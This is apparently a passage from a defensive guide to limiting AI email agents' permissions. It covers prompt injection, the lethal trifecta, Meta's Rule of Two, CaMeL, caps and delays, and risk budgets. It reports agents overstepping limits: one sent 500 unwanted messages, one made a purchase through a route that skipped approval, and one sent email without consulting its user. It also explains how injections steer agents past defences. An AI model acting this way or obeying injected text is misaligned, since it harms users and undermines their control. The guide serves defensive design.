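Expiry does much less against prompt injection, because a hostile email can stay in the inbox until the user renews the agent's access the next morning. Many services also renew short-lived tokens automatically, so expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token but not how long the agent can work. To limit that, the service must require the user to sign in again, which rules out overnight jobs.

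### Separate agents, and lists of recipients

Giving each account its own agent prevents a mistake in one account from spreading to another if the agents have separate credentials, files and memories. In practice, this means different computers or at least different user accounts on one computer. Mac's two agents had different names and jobs, which made them easier to manage but didn't separate their access.

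Real separation also prevents useful work. A work agent can't warn its user that a meeting clashes with a child's school play if it can't see the family calendar. Jesse Levey, a startup founder quoted by Mint, tried to have an agent manage his three children's activities and found that the information was spread over texts, WhatsApp, email, calendars and "maybe like 65 different apps". Most of an agent's value in a job like that comes from connecting the accounts.

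With a recipient list, the mail software refuses to send to any address the user hasn't approved. This blocks the simplest way to steal data by injection, since the attacker's address won't be on the list. The list doesn't help if the agent confuses two Marias who are both on it. It might not have helped Mac either, because a work agent's list could easily include an executive channel.

The drawback is that the agent can't answer new people, who may send a salesperson's most important emails. If it could reply to anybody who writes first, an attacker could write to it and ask for the private information. A safer compromise is to let it send strangers only a fixed acknowledgement, to which it can't add text.

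### Caps, delays and copies

Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that after the software engineer Chris Boyd gave an agent access to iMessage, it, by his account, sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts. A list of approved recipients could have spared the contacts, but his wife would presumably have been on it. A cap of 20 messages a day would have stopped the agent after the first 20.

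Caps must count the items affected, because a single command can delete thousands of messages. The connector or the mail service has to enforce them, rather than the agent. A limit on speed gives the user time to react. At one deletion a minute, a user who takes five minutes to reach the computer loses about five messages. Caps also slow legitimate bulk work. Clearing 20,000 old newsletters at 50 a day would take 400 days, so the user would need to lift the cap for the occasional supervised session. Neither kind of limit prevents a failure that needs only one action, such as forwarding a password-reset link.

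An email can't be reliably recalled once it is sent, but a delay before sending gives the user time to cancel it. Gmail's "undo send" feature allows at most 30 seconds, which is enough for a person who has just pressed the button but not for one whose agent is working unattended. The delay has to be long enough for someone to check the outgoing queue. If a user checks it every eight hours and the software holds each message for one hour, the user will see only about one message in eight before it is sent. Holding messages for eight hours would let the user see them all, but an exchange to arrange lunch for the next day might not finish in time.

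Delays also fail when an agent can act through a route they don't cover. Mint reports that Benning's shopping agent normally sent her a link to approve credit-card purchases. She had asked it to suggest alternatives to a swimsuit she had returned, but it bought one with store credit without her approval. According to Benning, the approval step applied only to credit cards. Similarly, an agent whose emails wait in a queue may still be able to send text immediately through a calendar invitation or shared document.

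Keeping deleted messages recoverable takes only some storage space. If the agent can move messages to the trash but can't empty it, the user has 30 days to notice a mistake. Gmail's "modify" permission works this way. The limit protects only against loss, so it doesn't help if the agent leaks a message.

Backups can restore what the trash doesn't keep, as long as the agent can't reach them. A folder that synchronises with a cloud service isn't enough by itself, because the service may delete its copy when the original is deleted. It is safest if the backup system collects copies using its own credential and the agent has no credential for the backup. With one backup a day, a failure can still destroy up to a day's work. Each backup is also another copy of the user's private mail that somebody has to protect.

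### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison warned in June 2025 against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta" because an outsider's text can then make the agent collect private information and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak.

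A mailbox has two of the three risk factors, since the mail is private and strangers can write to it. Restricting the agent to known senders helps somewhat, but attackers can take over a known sender's account, and forwarded messages contain text by other people. Removing the third factor, outside communication, is usually the practical choice, so the arrangement in *Agentic Email* blocks internet access as well as sending mail.

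Meta proposed a similar test in *Agents Rule of Two* in October 2025. It lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrusted inputs.
- The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change things or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these without supervision. If a task needs all three, the agent's actions need a person's approval or another reliable form of validation. For an email assistant, Meta's suggestions include reading only mail from trusted senders, or sending only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

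The two rules differ in how they treat deletion. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete messages but not send anything lacks one part of the trifecta, yet an injection could still make it empty the archive. Under Meta's rule, the agent has all three properties because deleting mail changes state. Meta's rule is therefore better for deciding what a mailbox agent may do.

Willison welcomed Meta's rule but objected to a diagram that labeled agents safe when they combined untrusted inputs with the power to change things. Such an agent can do harm even without access to private data, for example by posting abuse under its user's name. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

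Neither rule would clearly have prevented Mac's leak. His agents had private data and a way to send it, and an ordinary mistake was enough to expose it. The accounts of the incident mention no hostile text. Meta acknowledges that its rule addresses prompt injection and doesn't replace other protections against an agent's errors. A user who wants protection from both has to check every way the agent could reveal private data to other people, even if no stranger can write to the agent.

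A limit that applies only within one session can fail when sessions share data. Suppose an agent reads strangers' mail in a session where it can't send anything, and saves notes. If a second session can send and also reads those notes, it is exposed to the strangers' text too.

### Fixing the data flows in advance

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025, mostly at Google and ETH Zurich) describes CaMeL, a system meant to keep all three properties while controlling how data moves between them. One example is a request to send Bob a document he asked for at a meeting, where the notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name.

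1. A first model receives the user's request but never sees the notes. It writes a short program: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
2. A second model reads the notes and fills in the address and the name. It has no tools, so it can't act on any instructions it finds.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it.
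4. Before each action, the software compares the labels with a security policy. If the address came from notes that an outsider could have edited, and its owner isn't already allowed to read the document, the software stops and asks the user.

Hostile text in the notes can't add a step, such as deleting the mailbox, because the program was complete before any model read the notes. The text could still replace Bob's address with the attacker's, so the system also needs labels and policies. An earlier design by Willison, with one model that plans and another that reads, lacked these labels and policies.

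Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. It also used nearly three times as much text as ordinary tool use, so it costs more to run.

"Provable" here means that the agent can't take an action the policy forbids, provided the software has no bugs. The guarantee depends on the policy, which somebody has to write for each tool. A hostile email can still cause the agent to give the user a false summary. The agent can also still make its own mistakes, because the first model can misunderstand the user and write the wrong program. Some requests, such as "do what Maria asks in her email", don't fit the design because no model can write the program without reading the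 email first.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to plan for, because each click depends on what appears. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for the different screens the agent might see. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, leading models kept at most 57% of their normal performance under this design, a far larger loss than on AgentDojo. The design blocks injected instructions, but attackers could still alter a screen, for example with a fake button, to steer the agent into a branch that was in the plan but wrong for the situation.

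### Structural limits or measured safeguards

Willison advises against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage, even though 6,000 attacks on one agent failed. In his 2025 article on the trifecta, he also dismissed products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because attackers will look for the other 5%. A structural limit, such as giving the agent no way to send anything, works no matter how clever the attack is.

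Developers generally accept that they can't prevent every injection. In its post on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI compared the problem to scams, which nobody expects to eliminate, and argued for making attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Developers who take this approach layer safeguards and measure which attacks still succeed. The main argument for it is that an agent that can't combine private data with outside communication can't do much of what people want from it.

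Anthropic's settings for using Claude in shared work channels are an example. According to Anthropic's *personal connectors*, Claude asks before it starts using a person's own connections in a channel, and uses them only for that person's requests. The person can also review results before Claude posts them, which would have given Mac a chance to stop his bank report. These safeguards make a leak less likely, but users can choose to review only the results that a sensitive-content check flags, and then a private message that the check misses goes straight to the channel.

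The two sides disagree less about actions that a user can undo. Willison's advice is about irreversible damage, so it doesn't rule out an agent that labels mail or moves it to a recoverable trash. Measured safeguards seem adequate for these actions, since a miss wastes some time but the user can fix it. They are much less convincing for forwarding a password reset, where the user could lose their bank account after one miss and nobody can recall the message.

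For cases in between, the choice depends heavily on the number of attacks, as a rough calculation illustrates. If CaMeL's loss of seven percentage points carried over to a user with 2,500 requests a year, 175 more of them would fail. At five minutes each, that is about 15 hours of extra work. The earlier illustration of a mailbox agent had 0.013 expected harmful injections a year in the mildest case and 1.7 in a case with more attacks and a weaker model. If the stricter design prevented them all, it would save time in the mildest case only if recovering from one harmful injection took the user more than about 1,100 hours. In the other case, nine hours would be enough. A user who can't tell which case is theirs can still consider whether the agent's access would allow harm that takes 1,100 hours to fix, as a stolen identity might but a wrongly sorted inbox wouldn't.

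## Setting permissions from a risk budget

Aviation has the best-known example of dividing an accepted total risk among its parts. A catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces this target to the British aviation authority's work on Concorde, which began in the 1960s. The derivation is short:

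1. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. It roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them, so all the systems together got a limit of one per 10 million hours.
3. Analysing every hazard to check that total was impractical. The authority assumed that the systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways, and gave each an equal share.

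$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

Less severe failures have looser limits. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few passengers, and about once in 100,000 hours for one that causes physical distress and perhaps injuries.

The FAA warns that these numbers are not accident-rate goals. Meeting the one-in-a-billion figure isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Designers must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that the result would not be catastrophic.

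### What carries over to an agent

The basic method carries over well to agents. If the shares add up to no more than the total risk budget, the overall risk stays within it even when failures are correlated. It also makes sense to allow frequent small failures but very few large ones. The single-failure rule may be the most useful part, because under it no single action by an agent should be able to cause the worst loss the user can imagine.

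The British authority could start from an accident record, but nobody has established an acceptable yearly rate of harm from mailbox agents, so users have to choose one. They can reasonably base it on their own record. Someone who seriously misdirects one email every ten years has a yearly risk of about 10%, so a 1% limit for the agent is about ten times stricter. A provider with many users would need an even stricter limit.

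Aircraft engineers also have better reason to treat failures as independent, because they physically separate the parts. If designers can't show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts the set as a single failure. By that standard, an agent and an automated reviewer running on the same model would count as one safeguard.

Aviation also treats human error differently. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put numbers on pilots' errors. An analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly to a warning if they can recognise it and the response doesn't overload them. Making the same assumption about approval prompts would set the miss rate to zero, which contradicts the experiments described earlier.

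The FAA also limits its numbers to hazards it calls "statistically controllable". Prompt injection is hard to fit into that category because an attacker can rewrite an email until it works, so the prompt injection part of an agent's risk budget will always be the least reliable.

### The procedure

A risk budget is the largest cumulative risk or expected loss that someone will accept over a period, divided among kinds of action. Setting permissions from a risk budget takes five steps.

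1. Choose the period, the limit and the kind of harm it covers.
2. List the kinds of action, separating those the user can undo from those they can't.
3. For each kind, estimate the number of actions ($n$), the failure rate ($p$) and the cost of a failure.
4. Multiply each $n$ by its $p$, and by the miss rate ($m$) if someone or something checks the action first. Add the results and compare the sum with the limit.
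5. If the sum is too high, change the permission that contributes most, then calculate again.

For a small limit $B$ on the chance of harm, the test in step 4 is

$$n_1p_1m_1+n_2p_2m_2+\dots\le B$$

where $m$ is 1 for an action that nobody checks.

In step 2, an action stays in the same category whether or not a person approves it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that whether someone can undo an action depends on the action and how hard it is to undo in practice, not on who authorised it. For example, approval makes an agent less likely to send a wrong email, but a wrong email that has been sent is just as hard to undo.

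The easiest number to get is $n$. A user can run the agent with a read-only token for a week or two and count the actions it attempts. The failure rate is much harder to estimate, and for a new agent it will be partly a guess.

### A mailbox agent

This example applies the procedure to one mailbox, and all its inputs are invented. In a year the agent reads 18,250 messages, files 7,300, sends 1,825 and permanently deletes 730. Each filing, sending and deletion has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong. The user accepts a 1% yearly chance of irreversible harm, which for now means any wrong email sent or any wanted message permanently deleted.

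| Action | Per year | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Average cost of one | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File | 7,300 | 0.73 | 51.8% | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Send | 1,825 | 0.18 | 16.7% | 4 hours | 44 minutes |
| Permanently delete | 730 | 0.07 | 7.0% | 2 hours | 9 minutes |

Reading is missing from the table because its main danger is prompt injection, which needs a separate calculation.

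Irreversible harm needs a separate limit because the average loss from an agent's mistakes can stay small even when the rare failures are extremely harmful. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to judging agents by average loss. By that measure alone, the user should allow everything, since the agent's expected mistakes lose less than an hour a year and it surely saves much more than that. But an average loss of four hours per wrong email could mean that one in 100 loses 400 hours and the rest lose none.

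Filing a message doesn't count towards the 1% limit on irreversible harm, because the user can move the message back. Sending and deleting together carry a 22.5% chance of irreversible harm, far above the limit. Sending contributes more of that risk than deleting, so it is the first to address.

Asking the user to approve every email would take 15 hours a year at 30 seconds per email. If the user misses 40% of the bad ones, as participants did in the simulated day described earlier, the chance of a wrong send falls from 16.7% to about 7%, which is still seven times the 1% limit. To meet that limit, the user could miss only about one bad email in 18.

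Capping the number of unattended emails works better. With 100 a year, or about two a week, the chance of a wrong one is 1.0%, which uses the whole budget. But the user then has to write the other 1,725, because sending those through the same approval step would add about 6.7 percentage points of risk.

The risk from deletion is much easier to reduce. If the agent moves messages to the trash instead of permanently deleting them, the user has 30 days to notice a mistake. If the user misses one wrong deletion in ten, the yearly risk of losing a wanted message is still 0.7%. Archiving the messages avoids the deadline, and the only drawback is the storage space they take up.

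### Adding prompt injection

Suppose one message in 10,000 carries an attack, so the agent reads about 1.8 attacks a year. Anthropic reports that a single attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every successful attack causes irreversible harm, the yearly risk is about 0.4% with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The risk from injection could therefore be about a third of the budget or more than five times the budget, depending on the model.

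These rates come from unusually effective attacks, but the share of messages that carry an attack is a pure guess. If one message in 1,000 carries an attack, the two risks become 3.6% and 43%.

Stopping the agent from reading strangers' mail would remove most of this risk, but it would also make the agent much less useful. It is usually better to limit what a successful attack can do. If the agent can write only to approved addresses and can't permanently delete anything, perhaps one successful attack in ten would still cause irreversible harm. The yearly risk of such harm would then be 0.04% or 0.6%.

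### If the failure rate is ten times higher or lower

The one in 10,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Here are the same calculations for the agent's own failures at three rates:

| | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected misfiled messages a year | 7.3 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Chance of a wrong permanent deletion | 51.8% | 7.0% | 0.7% |
| Chance of a wrong send, no approval | 83.9% | 16.7% | 1.8% |
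| Chance of a wrong send, approval missing 40% | 51.8% | 7.0% | 0.7% |
| Unattended sends that fit within 1% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The decision about filing is the same in all three columns. Even at the highest rate, the user spends about 37 minutes a year putting messages back. Permanent deletion is also an easy decision. It would fit within the limit at the lowest rate, but it would use most of the budget to achieve something archiving does with almost no risk.

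Only the decision about sending emails changes. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, approval is far from enough to stay within the limit, and the agent can send almost nothing unattended. At one in 100,000, the user could let it send 1,000 emails a year unattended, or approve all 1,825, and stay within the limit, provided that injections add little. So a user or company with limited time for testing should use it to measure how often the agent wrongly sends emails.

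The choice of limit has just as much effect. Someone who accepts a 10% yearly risk could approve every email at the middle rate and stay within that limit, with some room left for injections. It makes little sense to argue over whether $p$ is one in 10,000 or one in 20,000 before deciding whether to accept a yearly risk of 1% or 10%.

### One budget for many agents

A company can keep each of its agents within an individual limit and still take on far more risk than it will tolerate. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, for a company with a daily exposure limit of $250,000. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order passed its individual check, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its limit. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit.

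The proposed remedy is a running account, kept by software that the agents can't influence. Before each action, the software charges the account for the loss likely to remain after any recovery, and refuses the action if the total would exceed the limit. This kept the company within its limit in all 300 runs. Halting the agents once losses reached the limit didn't work as well, because by then they had placed further orders. When losses were reported late, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit.

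The running account let through only 14% of the purchases in the rush, and ordinary orders then had to wait until the budget renewed. The result also somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because Mohammadi set the charges from the simulation's own loss figures, which a real company would have to estimate.

For one mailbox, a simple counter can track how much of the risk budget has been used. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, each email sent without approval uses 1/100 of the 1% budget, and each approved email uses 1/250 of it.

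Pan and colleagues apply a shared budget across the steps of a single task. Before each step, their system samples possible outcomes, gives extra weight to the worst ones, and checks whether the resulting risk estimate fits within the remaining budget. On Llama 3 70B, an old open-weight model, this reduced the success rate of indirect prompt injections from 45.5% to 14.0%. Simple rules and a language model's judgement determine how much of the budget each step uses, so the budget is a score and can't be read as a yearly probability of harm.

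### Are the inputs too uncertain?

This arithmetic can make guesses look like measurements. Nobody has published a rate of wrongly sent emails per action. The user in the example could not check the assumed rate either, because ruling out anything above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 emails without a failure, which this agent would need 16 years to send. The calculation then multiplies that rate by the share of hostile messages, which is also a guess.

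Ranking actions takes less precision than predicting losses. A user can see that permission for permanent deletion should be removed and permission for filing can stay without knowing whether $p$ is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The aviation target also rests on rough inputs, since the 10% was an estimate and the 100 ways to fail were an assumption. The FAA acknowledges that component failure rates are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates. It asks applicants who can't validate important inputs to build in extra caution or to show that the conclusion doesn't depend on those inputs. The table shows this for filing and deletion, where the conclusion is the same at all three failure rates.

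This reply is limited because the comparison across three rates moved all of them together, and real error rates may not move together. The agent sends two and a half times as many messages as it deletes, so if a deletion is more than two and a half times as likely to go wrong as an email, deletion becomes the larger risk. A user who can't tell whether the ratio of the two rates is above or below that threshold can't rank the two risks. The ranking doesn't matter much in this example, because archiving is easy enough to adopt either way.

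The user also can't tell from a ranking whether the total risk is acceptable. That requires knowing the actual level, and an error much smaller than a factor of ten can lead to the wrong conclusion. When Mohammadi set the charges at half their proper value, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs, and nothing in the account showed it. Charges at four times their proper value let through only 5% of the proposed purchases by value, but people notice when an agent refuses to work. A user who is unsure of a rate should therefore choose a high one.

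The reply is weakest for failures with a shared cause. In another version of the simulation, the event that made the agents buy also reduced the share of losses the company could recover from 75% to 25%. When the company relied on the sum of the usual charges, it exceeded its limit in 59% of runs. Mohammadi also examined records from AgentDojo and found that, on average, one planted instruction produced the same outside action in 84% of the runs that encountered it, even though the agents had different tasks. A company that ranks risks one agent at a time could put the risk of a shared failure near the bottom of every list and still suffer large losses within hours.

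Injection risk can also move from the bottom of the ranking to the top if an attacker targets the user. The ranking omits any action the user forgot to list, such as creating a rule that forwards all incoming mail.

For these cases, the user needs limits that don't depend on estimated failure rates. The FAA attributes the continued success of its approach to the combination of fail-safe design and numerical analysis. For a mailbox, the equivalent is to remove the few permissions that would allow a disaster, however low the estimated failure rate, and use the risk budget to set the rest.

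### The permissions

So far, the user could meet the 1% limit at the middle failure rate only by writing nearly all the emails. But the example has treated every wrong email as irreversible harm, which is too strict. A second email can correct the mistake if the agent tells Maria the wrong day, but not if it sends her someone's medical records.

Suppose 1,500 of the 1,825 emails are short replies, without attachments, to people on an approved list. If one wrong reply in 50 does harm that a follow-up can't fix, these emails add 0.3% to the yearly risk. The other 325 go to new people or contain something sensitive. If the agent proposed all of them for the user's approval, they would add 1.3%, so the agent may propose only 50 and the user writes the other 275, about five a week.

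| Action | Permission | Conditions | Yearly risk of irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and search | Allow | Password resets and bank mail go to another address | 0.04%, from injection at 0.2% success |
| Label, file and archive | Allow | The user can see a log | None; reversible |
| Move to trash | Capped at 10 a day | A backup the agent can't reach | Close to none while the backup works |
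| Reply to listed people, no attachments | Capped at 10 a day and 1,500 a year | The mail software enforces the list | 0.30% |
| Send any other email | Ask, capped at 50 a year | The prompt shows recipient, text and attachments | 0.20% |
| Delete permanently | Never | The token doesn't allow it | None |
| Change forwarding rules or account settings | Never | The token doesn't allow it | None |

The total is about 0.5%, which is half the budget. The other half is a margin for uncertainty in the inputs, and changes in some of them would use it up. At the 3.1% injection rate, the total is slightly above 1%, and the user should stop the agent from proposing the 50 sensitive emails. If the agent's own failure rate is one in 1,000, the total is about 5%, and even the routine replies need a much lower cap.

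The total is less sensitive to how well the user reviews emails. The 40% miss rate may be too low for an "ask" rule. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach that their "ask" rules sent back to them, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. With a cap of 50, the total would stay below 1% even if the user approved every bad email. It is a good idea to set the cap on an "ask" permission by assuming that the user will approve every prompt.

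"Never" has to be enforced by a limit that the agent can't get around, so an instruction in its prompt isn't enough. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes grading tools by risk and hiding the riskier ones, such as those for sending, deleting, sharing and paying, from an agent until the required authorisation is in place. This would suit the "ask" row, because the agent would have no tool for sending sensitive emails until the user authorised one.

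The backup needs occasional testing because it can fail without anyone noticing. For a hidden failure that could contribute to a disaster, the FAA accepts a design if the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure can stay hidden is at most one in 1,000. A backup that silently breaks once in ten years would need a test every three or four days to meet that standard. A mailbox backup can be tested less often. With a monthly test, there is less than a one in 10,000 chance per year that the agent wrongly deletes a message, the user doesn't notice in time, and the backup is broken.

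### When to revise them

A near miss should count as a failure even though it did no harm. *EqualAI CEO* (Vogel, 2026) describes how the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton's assistant sent an email without consulting her. Stanton called the email innocuous, but the same failure could have produced a damaging one. If the failure rate is one in 10,000, there is only about a 5% chance of a wrong email in the first 500. A user who sees one that early should assume the rate is higher than that, cut the caps to a tenth of their current level and look for the cause.

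A month without a reported failure is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Vogel cites a public record of 59 agent incidents compiled by the security firm Manifold. The median incident took 70 days to discover, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. These incidents probably differ a lot from a misplaced email, but 70 days is more than twice as long as Gmail keeps deleted messages.

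When the provider changes the model, the user can't wait 16 years to measure the new failure rate. The user can instead cut the caps to a tenth and rerun a few dozen past requests in a copy of the mailbox, including any that previously went wrong. If the results look the same as before, the user can gradually restore the caps. Some changes need less checking than others. For a modified aircraft, the FAA sometimes accepts a simple statement that the old analysis still applies and sometimes expects a new plan for showing that the aircraft is safe.

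Each new connector requires a new list of actions, including any new routes between accounts. When the software can't identify an action, Mohammadi assigns it the highest rate that might apply. By the same logic, a calendar connector that can invite outsiders should count as a way of sending email until the user has checked what the invitations can contain.

If routine replies rise from 1,500 to 3,000 a year, their share of the risk doubles to 0.6%. The caps keep this from happening unnoticed, as long as the user doesn't raise them whenever the agent reaches one. Both caps are necessary because a yearly cap alone would let the agent send 1,500 emails in an afternoon, and a daily cap alone would allow 3,650 in a year.

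Approvals need testing too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests tracking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and planting wrong proposals that the software will block even if the reviewer approves them. A company could plant one such email a week. It would need the reviewer to catch about 55 in a row, which would take just over a year, to show with 95% confidence that the reviewer misses no more than one bad email in 18.

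Users can also loosen permissions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests that after repeated approvals for the same recipient, the software could offer a rule that allows emails to that person while still asking about new recipients. Emails sent under this rule should still count towards the cap on routine replies, because twenty approvals in a row show that the user is happy for the agent to write to that person but are far too few to show that it will do so reliably.

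After removing a permission, the user should check with the mail service that the agent's access has ended. Vogel mentions that a tester of the same assistant Stanton used received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account.
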